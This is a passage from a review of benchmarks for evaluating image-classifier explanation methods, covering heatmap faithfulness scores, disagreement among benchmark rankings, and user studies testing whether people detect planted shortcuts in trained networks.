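The argument from easy cases works if whatever caused the failure also occurs in photographs. For example, a heatmap cannot separate colour from shape on either a drawn circle or a photographed car. But some failures have causes specific to the benchmark.

One such cause is the size of the parts. Hesse and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM and RISE had low completeness partly because the bird parts are fairly small. The last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 image, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. An eye 10 pixels wide fills about a tenth of a cell. The same methods might do well on a dog that fills half a photograph.

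The network can also cause a method to fail. Grad-CAM marked the wrong copy of an object in Rao and colleagues' mosaics, but their rebuilt network differed from ordinary ones. In the lesion study by Budding and colleagues, LRP did better on real MRI slices than on artificial noise, so a researcher who tested it only on noise would have underestimated it. Before predicting that a method will fail elsewhere, researchers should vary the suspected cause, for example by rendering the birds at twice the size.

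Hesse and colleagues tried a more realistic version of FunnyBirds, with photographs as backgrounds and textured bird parts. They report, without giving figures, that the networks learned to ignore these additions and that the results were largely unaffected, so they kept the simpler version. The trial suggests that realistic detail matters little when a network can ignore it. But in ordinary photographs the background often helps to predict the class, so a network is less likely to learn to ignore it. A harder test would show some classes of bird more often against particular backgrounds.

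Hesse and colleagues also think their findings translate well to real data, because several match earlier work. For example, a study with human participants had found that ProtoPNet's matches between patches made little sense to people. But agreement with earlier work also made a wrong number look plausible. Hesse and colleagues used the same finding to explain ProtoPNet's very low correctness score, which later turned out to come from an error in their code.

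### No agreed winner

If results carried over well, different benchmarks should tend to favour the same methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed sixteen benchmarks and compared the top methods in those where the researchers had named a winner. They found a clear lack of consensus.

They also noticed that some methods never came first, and suggest that these may be unreliable. This is weak evidence, because the methods had few chances to come first. The sixteen benchmarks tested 32 methods a total of 126 times, or about eight methods per benchmark. Thirteen methods appeared in only one benchmark, and none appeared in more than 11. If eight equally good methods were tested each time, a method in 11 benchmarks would still have a (7/8)¹¹ = 23% chance of never coming first.

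Generated images may not be the cause of the lack of consensus, because the benchmarks also differ in their networks, answer keys and scores, and some use photographs. A direct test would plant the same shortcut in generated images and in photographs, train the same kind of network on each set, rank the explanation methods on both with the same score, and compare the rankings.

### Photographs have no reliable ranking either

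Vandersmissen and Oramas compared eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs. AdaSISE, one of the less familiar ones, masks the image using the network's own feature maps, and TAME trains an extra component to produce the heatmaps. In the pointing game, a heatmap passes if its most important pixel lies inside a box around the labelled object. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game |
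|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 91.9% |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 92.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 86.3% |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 83.3% |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 80.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 83.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 81.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 89.5% |

Integrated Gradients ranks first on deletion and seventh on insertion. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.62, so a method that does well on one tends to do badly on the other.

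Vandersmissen and Oramas report a different correlation, calculated across photographs for one method at a time. It ranged from −0.64 to −0.72, and they conclude that insertion and deletion encode opposite notions of a good explanation. But differences in the network's scores between photographs could produce this result on their own. If the network gives the correct class a score of 0.9 for one photograph and 0.1 for another, the areas under both curves will tend to be larger for the first, whatever the heatmap looks like. A large area is good for insertion and bad for deletion, so the correlation would be negative even if every heatmap were equally good. The table is better evidence of a conflict, because it averages every method over the same photographs.

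Part of the conflict comes from how grainy the heatmaps are. RISE and Grad-CAM produce smooth blobs, while gradient methods produce scattered dots. In Vandersmissen and Oramas's tests, blurring the maps improved SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.387 to 0.565 but worsened Integrated Gradients' deletion score from 0.059 to 0.134. A method's rank can therefore depend on whether its maps are blurred afterward.

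The pointing game was almost unrelated to the other scores, with correlations mostly between −0.2 and 0.1. Most heatmaps passed it, which leaves little variation to correlate, but Vandersmissen and Oramas reasonably conclude that locating an object differs from explaining a prediction. Many benchmarks with generated images also score location, but their masks are meant to mark what the network needs, while a box around a photographed object may not mark this. A method could do well on such a benchmark and badly on deletion with photographs simply because the two scores measure different things.

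Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared 14 scores. They applied each score to nine heatmap methods and three null baselines, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 small CIFAR10 images with one. To measure whether two scores rank the methods alike, they used Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is

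τ = (p − q) / (p + q),

where p is the number of pairs of methods that both scores put in the same order and q is the number they put in opposite orders. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, and a τ of 0.9 means that about 95% of them are in the same order.

Some scores were nearly redundant. The τ between two measures of how concentrated a heatmap is was 0.94 to 1.0, and between two measures of how much it changes under small disturbances it was 0.88 to 1.0. The faithfulness scores agreed much less. With black as the filling, no two of them correlated significantly on all three combinations of network and dataset.

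Changing the filling also changed the rankings. For Pixel Flipping, another name for deletion, τ between two fillings was sometimes below 0.2. For Selectivity, which removes whole patches, it stayed above 0.85. Vandersmissen and Oramas found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between versions of deletion, which seems to contradict the Pixel Flipping result. Both results could be right if they again compared photographs rather than methods. A photograph that the network recognises confidently would get a large area with any filling, even if the filling changed which method ranked first.

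The null baselines were a random map, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of every image. None of the faithfulness scores consistently ranked all three badly. The bright spot is a debatable null baseline because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a good score might rank it above a poor method. A high rank for the random map is harder to justify, yet it did well on Pixel Flipping and Selectivity with ResNet-50. Removing scattered pieces probably makes the whole photograph unlike those the network was trained on, which lowers the class score quickly.

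These problems make it hard to check whether results carry over. If a method ranks first on rendered birds but fifth on the deletion test with photographs, the ranking from the photographs may be the wrong one.

### Treating each image as a rater

Psychologists often have no correct answer to compare a test with either, so they check whether it gives consistent results. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* applies this idea to mosaics of four photographs. Each mosaic acts as a rater that ranks the heatmap methods, and Krippendorff's α measures how well the raters agree:

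α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, the ranking by precision (the share of positive importance on photographs of the right class) had an α of 0.88 with a ResNet50, meaning that rankings from different mosaics differed only 12% as much as random rankings would. For mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet, α was 0.71. With VGG11, a smaller network, α never reached 0.6.

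A second check used Spearman's correlation to test whether the same mosaics were difficult for every method. Most correlations were below 0.8, but some were close to 1 for mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, which the networks distinguished poorly. Heatmap methods can therefore fail on the same images when the network has difficulty telling the classes apart, so a low score on such images is little evidence about any one method.

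Consistency is necessary for a good score but doesn't guarantee one. A method that marked only one pixel in the right photograph would have perfect precision, just as it would have a perfect mass score. The ranking of methods can also be consistent on one kind of image and different on another. In this study, the order mostly changed between the three sets of mosaics, even though all the images were photographs and the networks were the same. Results may therefore not carry over even from one set of photographs to another, and users would benefit from testing methods on images like their own.

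### Can people find the bias?

Even a faithful heatmap is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Schuessler and colleagues built Two4Two, a generator of abstract animals, partly to test whether this happens. They wanted animals that participants had never seen because prior knowledge can interfere. In an earlier study with photographs, for example, some participants had started reasoning about horse-riding equipment. They first showed 30 people a grid of images sorted by the network's score. 83% of the participants noticed that the network used the position of the limbs, but only 43% noticed that it used colour and 47% rotation.

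The larger study by Sixt and colleagues used two animals, Peeky, whose legs move inwards, and Stretchy, whose legs move outwards. Leg position ran from 0 to 1, and the two animals were equally likely between 0.48 and 0.52. In that range, colour gave the network extra information, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape was also correlated with the animal, but only where leg position already determined the animal. Background and posture were independent of the animal.

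Sixt and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time to measure which ones the trained network used. R² is the share of the variation in the score change explained by a straight-line relationship with the attribute.

| Attribute | Predictions that changed | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending (posture) | 3.6% | 0.000 |
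| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The study recruited 240 people, kept 192 after excluding poor responses, and gave each person one of three explanations. The baseline was a grid of 50 plain examples in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The second group saw concepts, shown as highlighted regions in groups of example images.

The third group saw counterfactuals, images altered to change the network's score. The network was invertible, so it could turn an image x into features φ(x) and features back into an image. Its score was w·φ(x) + b. Adding αw to the features and converting them back gives a new image whose score differs from the original's by exactly α(w·w).

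Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | People | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Plain examples | 71 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Concepts | 59 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

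Overall, counterfactuals did not differ significantly from plain examples (p = 0.44). They helped people find the legs and the colour bias but made them worse at dismissing the background. The altered images had slightly different backgrounds, and 12 participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. Scoring that answer as wrong may be a little harsh, because changing the background altered 2.6% of the network's predictions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, although the background had no consistent direction of effect.

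Participants who saw concepts did worse on all five attributes than the 50% they would have got by guessing, which is strange. Sixt and colleagues explain that participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, while the concepts often highlighted the whole animal. That could easily make people guess, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than guessing, including on the background, which one participant described as not highlighted in some rows. Somebody should repeat this part of the study before concluding that concepts mislead people. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one method with the baseline would cost about £1,400.

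People can also find concepts sensible without learning anything about a model's biases. *FaCT* (2025), for example, asked 38 participants whether concepts looked interpretable. The study covered 200 of the method's own concepts and 60 from a baseline, each shown with the ten images that activated it most. Participants were divided among ten sets of questions, so each question received about four answers. This design measures plausibility. Testing whether participants could spot a shortcut would require a different design.

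### Planted shortcuts in photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested both heatmaps and users on photographs with a planted shortcut. The backgrounds in the bird-and-dog network's training photographs revealed which animal was shown. They compared 15 kinds of heatmap with the background region using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

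The published similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 come from a lenient comparison. The reference was the background mask multiplied by the same method's heatmap for the background without the animal, so a method that drew the same arbitrary pattern both times would also score well. Against the mask alone, the similarities ranged from 0.06 to 0.70. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary between noisy copies of an image, scored highest in the lenient comparison (0.98) but only 0.08 against the mask alone.

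In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model. The median ratings for the three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that used the background as a shortcut. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some still recommended the model.

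Users were more decisive about models with other faults, such as wrong training labels, and said they relied mainly on the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may be because people can recognise dog breeds themselves. The link between good heatmaps and hesitant users is also indirect, because the similarity scores came from the bird-and-dog network, while users judged a dog-breed classifier.

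In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. To confirm that a model used the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and checked that more than 85% of the predictions switched to the shortcut's class. For a normal model, at most 10% could switch.

Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores (which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the researcher defines), the most influential training images, or predictions alone. The table gives the median willingness to recommend each model on the same 1-to-5 scale.

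| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective when people didn't know about the shortcut. That is right if an effective explanation must lead people to reject the model, since a median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. These explanations seem to have made people more doubtful without showing them what was wrong. Only people who saw TCAV and had been warned gave the shortcut model a median rating below 3.

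Warning people can also mislead them, because heatmaps can seem to confirm a false suspicion. For dog photographs with an added tag, plain gradient maps had a similarity to the tag's region of 0.76 for a normal model and 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag. A user looking for the tag would probably have concluded that both models relied on it.

Predictions alone did much better in Two4Two than here. One likely reason is that the Two4Two grid showed many combinations of colour, shape and leg position, so people could see which attributes went with which answers. If a tag never appears in the photographs a user sees, neither the predictions nor a heatmap can show how it affects the model. A generator could give users a row of images in which only one attribute changes, with the model's score under each, although somebody would still have to think of the attribute to vary. Such a row would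 isolate attributes as the counterfactuals did, without the accidental changes to the background, and be a stronger baseline for new explanation methods than a grid of random examples.
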